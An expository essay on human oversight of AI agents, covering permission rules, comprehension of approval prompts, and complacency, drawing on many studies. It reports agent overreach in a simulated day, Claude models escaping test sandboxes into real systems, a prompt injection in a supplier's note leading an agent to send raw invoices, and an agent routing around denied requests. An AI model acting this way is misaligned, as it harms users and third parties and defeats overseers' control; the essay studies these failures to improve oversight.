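The shop owner is unlikely to write Bash(python:\*) by hand. Rules in everyday language might be easier, and six of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed accept them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version in which people set one rule for each of four consequences that anyone can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they could let the agent act automatically, require it to ask first, or forbid the action.

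In early August 2026, Yan recruited US residents online who did not work in the software industry, and analysed the results of 113 people. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an AI assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a journey to the airport and finished some travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, announcing the trip publicly and reading the user's private messages.

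One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set the four rules before the day began and decided only the cases those rules referred to them. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for this group.

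| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the better-protected participants weren't just refusing everything.

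Participants used few of their 140 rules to allow or block actions in advance. They set 114 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "automatic". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions prompted participants for a decision, and they approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

People usually chose "ask" when no firm rule fitted their answers to earlier examples. Before the simulated day, Yan had shown every participant two examples from each category, such as paying a small fee for something they had requested and buying an extra they had not. When a participant's two answers differed, no single firm rule would have fitted both, and in 53 of 66 such cases the participant later chose "ask". But people often avoided committing themselves even when their answers agreed. In 22 cases a participant answered "automatic" to both examples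 or "never" to both, and in only half of these did they choose the matching rule.

Choosing the right rule for access to private information depended heavily on foresight. During the simulated day, the assistant had no legitimate need for such access, so "never" would have blocked every intrusion without hindering its work. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Participants could not have known that no good reason would arise, and a cautious person might well want to keep the option open. When prompted, participants let the assistant read their private messages in 17 of 23 cases.

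Some of them were reversing their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant whose rule was "ask" received a prompt for a kind of overreach to which they had earlier answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these 56 prompts. They may have reconsidered for good reasons, but Yan did not ask them why.

People who had set rules approved actions at the prompt much more often than the other groups did, and they had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Part of the reason could be that those most opposed to an action had already blocked it with a rule and so never saw the prompt. That cannot fully explain the difference, because 60 percent of all 245 overreach actions in this group went ahead, even counting those that the rules blocked, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume that any action that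 still triggers a prompt is more or less acceptable, but the experiment cannot establish this.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. Like the Facebook users, the people with the weakest protection did not realize it was weak. The rules did not reliably save time either. They cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when Yan included the time spent setting them, the average total was 129 seconds with rules and 142 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The saving might grow over months of use, since people would set the rules only once.

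Assignment to the groups was not fully random. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people in the original random assignment, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything was larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

The simulation is a more serious limitation. Nobody stood to lose real money or have their own messages read, and a typical session lasted eleven minutes. People might guard their own bank accounts more carefully, or they might become careless after weeks of prompts. The study also defined "overreach" strictly. One of the seven actions it counted was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed. Many users would consider that call helpful. The three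 designs also differed in several ways, so Yan can compare them only as wholes. The experiment is good evidence that letting people write broad rules does not in itself protect them, but weaker evidence that writing the rules made them less careful.

In a working agent, permission rules would also depend on software to categorize every tool correctly, often from only the developer's description. Yan's participants did not face this problem because Yan had categorized the 18 actions by hand. Yan built a system to categorize tools with a Claude model and tested it on 120 tools that people had already labelled. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that belonged in the blocked category. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11 percent, because most of the system's mistakes were high-confidence ones. An operator who chose "never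 delete anything" would see that rule on the screen but have no way of knowing which tools it failed to block.

### A mistake by specialists

Expert knowledge does not prevent this kind of blindness, as Anthropic discovered in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers inside an environment that should have no connection to the outside world. An outside firm, Irregular, provided some of the environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

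It did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew the test machines were online until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, which it did only because OpenAI had disclosed an escape by its own models. By then, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

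A fourth case was discovered later, in August, though it had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic found that all four cases had occurred in tests built by the same partner.

The people involved were security professionals doing their job, unlike the volunteers in the encryption test, for whom security was a chore to finish before sending an email. Nothing suggests that they didn't know how to disconnect a machine from the internet, but they wrongly believed someone had done so. The tests ran normally with or without a connection, so there was no obvious sign of the mistake. The professionals also told the model as fact that the machine was disconnected.

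A simple check of the connection before each test could have helped, though more expertise of the same sort probably would not have. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It reviewed its internal tests and found various other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the tester is wrong about the connection.

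## Understanding a single permission request

A rule set to "ask", as most were in Yan's experiment, only postpones the decision until the permission prompt appears. Some wrong answers come from operators who no longer read the prompts, but an operator can also read a prompt carefully and misunderstand it. Comprehension therefore needs a separate test of whether operators who are paying full attention can tell a safe action from a dangerous one.

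### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* traces to research on the limits of the senses, separates a person's skill from their caution. Counting missed threats can't separate the two, because an operator who denied every request would miss none. For permission prompts, a hit is a dangerous request that the operator denies, a miss is a dangerous request that the operator approves, and a false alarm is a safe request that the operator denies.

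The theory assumes that each request gives the operator some impression of danger. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but some safe ones look alarming and some dangerous ones look dull, so the two ranges overlap. The operator denies whatever looks worse than a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and safe requests make, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and it reflects how ready the person is to say no. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check an AI system's work:

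d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

A test that counts only missed threats would give the same score to two operators who each miss 34 percent of them, even if one is much better at telling threats from safe actions. Both operators have a hit rate of 66 percent, and z(0.66) is 0.41. If one wrongly blocks 2 percent of safe actions, that operator's sensitivity is 0.41 + 2.05, or about 2.5. If the other wrongly blocks 45 percent, the sensitivity is 0.41 + 0.13, or about 0.5.

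The two operators need different help. The operator with a sensitivity of 2.5 has a criterion of about 0.8, which means they are very reluctant to refuse. If they became cautious enough to block 11 percent of safe actions, they would catch 89 percent of threats without learning anything new. The other operator would catch only about 6 percent of threats if they cut their false alarms to 2 percent. Telling this person to be more or less careful only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so they need more knowledge or a clearer prompt.

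### What phone users understood

Research on phone permissions provides a historical baseline. In 2011, Android listed the permissions an app wanted just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person. In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions when they installed an app. Ten of the interviewees had never noticed the list.

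People understood permission warnings poorly even when they had to look at them. Each online respondent saw three warnings and chose from a set of options what each one allowed. An answer was marked correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. By this strict standard, 21 percent of answers were correct, and only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions (about 3 percent) got them all right. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct option.

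The interviews came closer to testing comprehension under full attention. Participants read aloud the permissions of an app they already used and explained each one, getting 39 percent right on average. When asked whether the app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge, nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly believed that it could. One of the eleven had done some Android programming but didn't know that sending texts required a separate permission. To work out what an app can't do, a user has to know which permissions are missing from its list, and Android had 134 permissions in total.

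The wording made permissions even harder to understand. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32 percent of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35 percent knew it concerned calls. Felt and colleagues recommended naming the risk instead of the technical resource, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access".

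These tests measured whether people knew what a permission meant, not whether they could tell a harmful app from a harmless one, so they yield no figure for sensitivity. They do suggest that people can reject an app because of its permissions without understanding those permissions. Five interviewees convincingly described rejecting apps for this reason, but one of them could not explain any permission correctly and another explained only two out of seven.

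### A warning that more people obeyed

Google's Chrome browser warns users when it cannot confirm that their connection to a website is private. An attacker may be intercepting the traffic, or the website's owner may merely have set the site up badly. The old warning explained that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced this with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link for continuing to the site behind another link marked "Advanced".

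In the summer of 2014 they tested the changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

| Warning | Share of warnings after which users turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later. Presentation clearly matters, but the new wording had very little effect on what people did. It improved their understanding somewhat more. In a survey with two possible answers, the share of respondents who identified the danger as a hacker reading their email, rather than malware, rose from 37.7 to 49.2 percent, which is about what random guessing would produce.

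Felt and colleagues mainly wanted a warning that people understood, and they wrote that they had failed. They also could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. The redesign may therefore have changed only the criterion, making people readier to turn back from dangerous and harmless sites alike. That may be acceptable for a browser warning, which most users saw once a month or less. An agent's operator may see dozens of prompts a day, most of them for legitimate steps, and a bright blue "Deny" button would lead the operator to block many of those too.

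### How software practitioners decide

Some people who build software say they don't fully understand what their AI agents do, though they ought to understand an agent's requests better than phone users understood Android's. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Seventy-three percent of the survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did. The interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, were less sure, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

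Practitioners can mostly see the files an agent has changed, its logs, its finished output and whatever reasoning it displays. About three-quarters of the respondents review the changes by hand. Practitioners know much less about how an agent chooses its next step, why it requests permission for one action and not another, what happens to their data, and what any helper agents are doing in the background. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected. Sixty-three percent of respondents had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed to take.

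With so much hidden from them, respondents rely on rules of thumb. Fewer than half (48 percent) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skim them, about as many check the file named in the request, and a fifth approve by default. Nearly all (98 percent) are more willing to approve read-only requests, and large majorities are more willing when the agent works in an isolated environment or when the access has clear bounds. But 69 percent are less willing to allow deletion, and 67 percent are less willing to approve a request that does not fit the task. Sixty-two percent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never grant administrator rights.

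Checking a request against the task is a good habit, because the operator knows the task better than anyone. Judging a request by whether it reads or deletes is less reliable, because an agent that reads a file of passwords can do far more harm than one that deletes a folder it can rebuild in a minute. The ban on sensitive data would protect the passwords only if the operator could tell from the file name that the file contained them.

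Even the meaning of "deny" can be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set. A refusal may block only a specific command when the operator meant to rule out the action altogether. Salerno and colleagues want agents to offer these as separate options.

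Practitioners reported all of this about themselves, and the researchers recruited them largely through professional contacts and online communities. The findings describe how people decide but don't show how often their decisions are correct.

### A game with right answers

A browser game has produced decisions that can be marked right or wrong. The player supervises a coding agent for 60 seconds and approves or denies its commands, some of them routine and some of them attacks. In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reported on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. That is about ten decisions per play, or six seconds for each. The average player approved a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to catch than others:

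| Kind of threat | Example | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | planting a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | displaying a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

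Players also blocked many safe commands. Forty-five percent refused "rm -rf dist/", which clears a folder of generated files before the software rebuilds them. Fifty-nine percent refused a command that told the agent to fetch packages from an internal company server. The practitioners' rules of thumb would produce errors like these, since displaying a password file counts as reading and clearing a build folder counts as deletion, but nobody asked the players for their reasons.

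About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but a typical game contained only three or four, and some players caught them all by blocking everything. Only 21 percent caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7 percent approved every prompt. Scalex.dev does not publish an overall false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the players' sensitivity from the published figures. If players had blocked all safe commands as often as they blocked "rm -rf dist/", their sensitivity would be about 0.5, the same as the weaker operator's in the earlier example. Their actual sensitivity is presumably higher, because the site singled out that command for being blocked so often.

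These rates do not carry over directly to work. Players had seconds to decide, could lose only points, and knew that they were looking for attacks. They were also judging requests on an imaginary computer. Forty-six percent approved a command that displays a personal settings file, which is harmless unless the owner keeps passwords there. An operator at work would know whether the file contained passwords. With more time and a familiar project, people's sensitivity should be higher than in the game.

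The frequency of threats has the opposite effect. About 34 percent of the game's commands were threats, whereas threats are rare at work, so a sensible person there would set a higher threshold for denying a request. Someone who minds both kinds of error equally should deny a request only when the evidence for danger outweighs the odds that a request is safe. Those odds are about 2 to 1 in the game, but 99 to 1 if one request in a hundred is dangerous. An operator with a sensitivity of 2.5 who followed this rule would miss about 17 percent of threats in the game and about 73 percent at the lower rate, with no loss of skill. Real operators should mind a missed attack much more than a needless refusal, which would lower the threshold. Still, the calculation suggests how much the miss rate can change with the frequency of threats alone, and an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers did find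 a much higher miss rate than the game's. The table's ranking of threats is probably more reliable than its percentages, and scalex.dev recommends the figures mainly for such comparisons.

### Requests that nobody could judge

The threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65 percent approved. The command makes npm, a tool for JavaScript projects, run whatever is listed under "analyze" in a project file. This is usually a harmless script that reports the size of the program, but in the game it also sent the report to an unknown server.

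Players had reason to object to such prompts, because the text "npm run analyze" is the same whether the entry is harmless or malicious. Even a skilled operator cannot tell two identical requests apart. In signal detection theory, the ranges for safe and dangerous requests overlap completely, so sensitivity is zero. Operators can still choose how often to refuse, but they will refuse the same share of safe and dangerous requests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also distinguishes between whether the overseer has access to the signs of trouble and whether the overseer can detect them.

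Prompts like this have contributed to real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. In 31 reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not what the command would do. Public reports are not enough to estimate what share of all prompts have this defect, but they show that it occurs outside games.

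The objection applies less to the game than it first appears to, because the log just above the prompt showed the suspicious entry. Players approved the three disguised commands of this type 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attempts to send data out or run outside code. Those who approved them either did not read the entry or did not connect it with the command. A real operator may have a harder job. As scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* points out, an agent may be able to edit a file without approval and later request permission to run it under an innocent name.

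A skilled operator can recognise when the text of a request doesn't show what a command will do, and open the file instead of guessing. Someone who assumes that "npm run analyze" only runs an analysis, not knowing that the command can run anything, has a competence gap. An expert who knows this but would have to read every file the agent has changed in the last hour is short of time rather than skill.

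*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tried to measure how much of the fault lies in the prompt. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and request permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

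Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt. The simplest gave a short description of the action. A more detailed one added the exact file and recipient. A third also displayed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log version but joined them up, stating for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It left the reader to decide whether that broke the restriction. The sensitivities below follow from each group's combined approval rates:

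| Prompt | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, joined up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

Untrained people approved fewer than half as many dangerous requests with the fullest prompt as with the short one. Part of the improvement was greater caution, since they also refused a few more safe requests, but they did get better at telling the two apart. Most of the benefit came from having the facts. Connecting those facts reduced dangerous approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be chance, since the 95 percent credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points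 to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests whether or not the prompt connected the facts.

The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much ordinary prompts are to blame. The two simpler versions did not display the user's restriction, but a real user would remember at least part of what they had asked for. People took about twice as long over each decision with the better prompts. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, volunteers still approved about a quarter of the dangerous requests. Missing information can't explain these errors, so they are better evidence of a competence gap, although unpaid volunteers with nothing at stake may also have made less effort than people protecting their own invoices.

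A prompt can explain consequences only as accurately as the software works them out. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 violations. It identified 107, reported insufficient evidence to judge six, and missed seven.

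## Complacency and habituation

An operator who can recognise a dangerous request may still approve it because they have stopped reading requests closely. The shop owner might read the first few permission prompts carefully, find them all harmless, and three weeks later click "allow" while serving a customer. The owner still knows as much about their files as they did on the first day, so teaching them more about files would not help.

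### Four kinds of lapse

At least four processes can lead to that careless click, and they have different causes.

Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. For example, a business owner who has added up twenty of the system's weekly totals and found them all correct doesn't bother to add up the twenty-first.

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. If the agent labels a genuine invoice as a duplicate and the owner deletes it on that advice, the owner has made an error of commission. Researchers also count errors of omission as automation bias. In these, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission are hard to tell apart from complacency.

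Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning that they see repeatedly. It doesn't require trust in the agent. An owner who thinks the agent is unreliable may still stop taking in the words of a prompt that has appeared sixty times that day.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect problems during a long watch, and it can affect first-time users of a system. Watching for rare failures is tiring. People who monitored a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes reported a high workload and detected fewer hazards as the drive went on.

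A break should help with the vigilance decrement, but an operator who trusts the agent will still trust it afterward. Showing fewer prompts should slow habituation, though it would do less to reduce complacency if the remaining prompts also turned out to be harmless.

### A simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on complacency comes from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a personal-computer flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main design in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, with results from 24 adults.

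Participants manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted out of position. The software usually detected the fault, switched on a red light and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

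In one group, the software caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of the people and 9 of every 16 for the other half, and these rates never changed. In the second group, the software switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

The groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did all three tasks by hand, and they were about equally good when they first used the software. A gap opened within about 20 minutes. People whose software varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

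It made no significant difference whether the constant software missed one fault in eight or nearly half of them. The subgroups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result still suggests that people weren't simply matching their checking to the quality of the software. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that people form a view of a device early and stop revising it if the device performs consistently.

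Complacency also depended on having something else to do. In a further experiment, people whose only task was watching the gauges detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the software was. An agent's operator is seldom in that position, because the point of using an agent is to get on with other work. Operators who run three or more agents at once have even less attention for each.

Spotting a drifting pointer requires good eyesight but little knowledge, so the experiment isolates attention well but only loosely resembles an agent's permission prompts. The software was also much less reliable than any agent a company would sell. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could be just as harmful with automation that was right 99 percent of the time or more. With automation that reliable, an operator might see hundreds of correct actions before the first bad one.

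### Experts become complacent too

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which occurred in teams as well as individuals. They described both problems as largely failures of attention.

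Green was slightly more hopeful about training in a later review, but the two conclusions are compatible. Training operators may improve their checking somewhat, but a company should not expect a warning such as "always read the command carefully" to keep them reading.

An operator's failure to keep checking does not come from a competence gap if a highly skilled person in the same job would soon have stopped too. The fault lies mainly in the job, which has left the operator without what Sterz and colleagues call self-control.

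### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request when they aren't expecting one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which they did in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

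Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the other kinds of lapse. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen many similar boxes, worked for some time and watched the agent do many harmless things, any of which could weaken attention.

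Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline also comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have included more people who click quickly, since they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it accounts for few of the misses. Testers who saw the command early blocked it only about 17 percent of the time. Had all 1,053 testers blocked it at that rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4 percent. Among testers who had already answered 50 prompts, fatigue would explain about an eighth of the misses. These estimates are probably a little low, because the "early" testers had also answered some prompts. Even so, limiting the number of prompts per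 session would not have prevented most of the misses.

### Why so many missed it early on

The testers may already have been in the habit of approving permission prompts automatically. Anthropic writes that these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day, and another Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. After months of such work, a developer might approve even the first prompt of a new session without thinking. Anthropic calls the testers "paid developers" in a chart caption but does not report how much they had used coding agents before, so it is unclear how many had formed this habit.

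Some testers may not have understood the command. Players of scalex.dev's browser game approved only about 12 percent of obviously destructive commands, even though they spent only about six seconds on each decision. If Anthropic's commands were as obviously destructive, most testers could probably have recognised the danger had they been looking for it. The comparison is rough because the players knew attacks were coming, and Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous but does not list them.

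The testers also had little to lose. They were being paid to complete a coding task on someone else's system, which they could reasonably assume was disposable. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were more willing to approve a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Many of the testers might have stopped to read the command if it had threatened their own photographs. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would alone at home.

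Weak understanding seems the least likely of these explanations for most of the early misses, but the published results can't separate habit from low stakes. Researchers could measure understanding by showing testers the same command again afterwards and asking whether it was dangerous. They could roughly estimate the effect of habit by comparing daily users of coding agents with people who had never used one. They could also examine the effect of stakes by running the test on people's own projects, which would only require changing the text of the prompt.

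Anthropic also reports no refusal rate for the experiment's safe prompts, so nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity. For all these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often operators would stop a dangerous command on their own computers. It is much better evidence that showing people a dangerous command in readable form does not ensure that they will stop it.

### What an approval rate can show

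Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. This may well be true, but it can't be established from the approval rate alone.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect operator would deny that one request and approve the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9 percent. Real users approve less than that. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, f the share of safe requests that the operator denies, and m the share of dangerous requests that the operator approves. Then:

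approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × m

When dangerous requests are rare, an operator's approval rate depends almost entirely on how they treat safe requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous (p = 0.001), an operator who catches every dangerous request and denies 2.9 percent of the safe ones approves 97 percent of all requests, and so does an operator who misses every dangerous request and denies 3 percent of the safe ones.

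Nobody has published the true value of p for Claude Code's prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model reviewed nearly a million agent actions taken through the API that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. It judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are presumably what somebody wanted, which suggests that p is lower than 0.8 percent. But agents usually need no approval to read a file, so the actions that trigger a prompt are riskier than average, and p may be higher than this figure suggests.

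*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, put the approval rate at 93 percent, so the rate may have risen. Habituation could explain a rise, but so could a better model that requested fewer bad commands or a change in who was using the product.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. So people do not approve everything Claude Code shows them. A plan arrives less often than a permission prompt, describes the work in ordinary language, and concerns something the user understands, which is what they wanted done. The shop owner who cannot judge a line of code can see at once that the agent plans to sort the receipts by supplier instead of by month.

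The gap does not prove that users are careless about commands, though. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal way of revising it, whereas rejecting a command usually means that something is wrong. The 39 percent figure also does not measure how many bad plans users let through.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, found a similar contrast between reviewing code and approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The finished code does not show everything the agent did to produce it, so a developer could read every line and never learn that the agent had opened a file of passwords.

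Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than other developers to report approving at least one type of action without close review. This fits the finding that instructions do not prevent automation bias, but heavy use could also explain it, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and "at least one type of action" is an easy threshold to meet.

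People may also approve without reading because they are short of time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software should not treat them as a stable preference. Otherwise an agent that offered to stop asking after the tenth approval would turn approvals given out of tiredness into a standing rule.

Some users turn the prompts off altogether. Of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. They think the two problems are connected, because users switch prompts off when they get hundreds that explain little. Uninformative prompts also give users less reason to read later ones.

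### Reviewers who approve more as they go on

If operators become habituated over months, each one should check less as time passes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a set of changes proposed for a shared software project, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

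Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier work is unlikely to explain the change. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

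Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the reviewers' behavior best. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. Their strongest evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

A weakness of that argument is that the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look. If an agent's code improves, a careful reviewer will approve more of it and comment less, which would produce the same correlation. The four main agents in the study all received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that could be time in a queue.

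Reviewers also varied widely, with just over half becoming more approving and 28 percent becoming less so. To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many defects each reviewer missed early on and later. If reviewers approved more and the share of defective code among their approvals stayed the same or fell, their trust was justified.

### Experienced users who interrupt more

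Anthropic's February 2026 usage study supports a more favourable view of people who stop approving each action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn here is the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

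Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experts let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The experts' approach may well be the better use of limited attention, because an operator who is not answering fifty routine prompts can concentrate on the few moments that matter. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to hope so, since people who had nothing else to do monitored very well. But an operator who lets the agent run is likely to turn to other work, and the experiment suggests that monitoring could then suffer.

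The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, concluding that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but even experienced users did not interrupt about 91 percent of turns.

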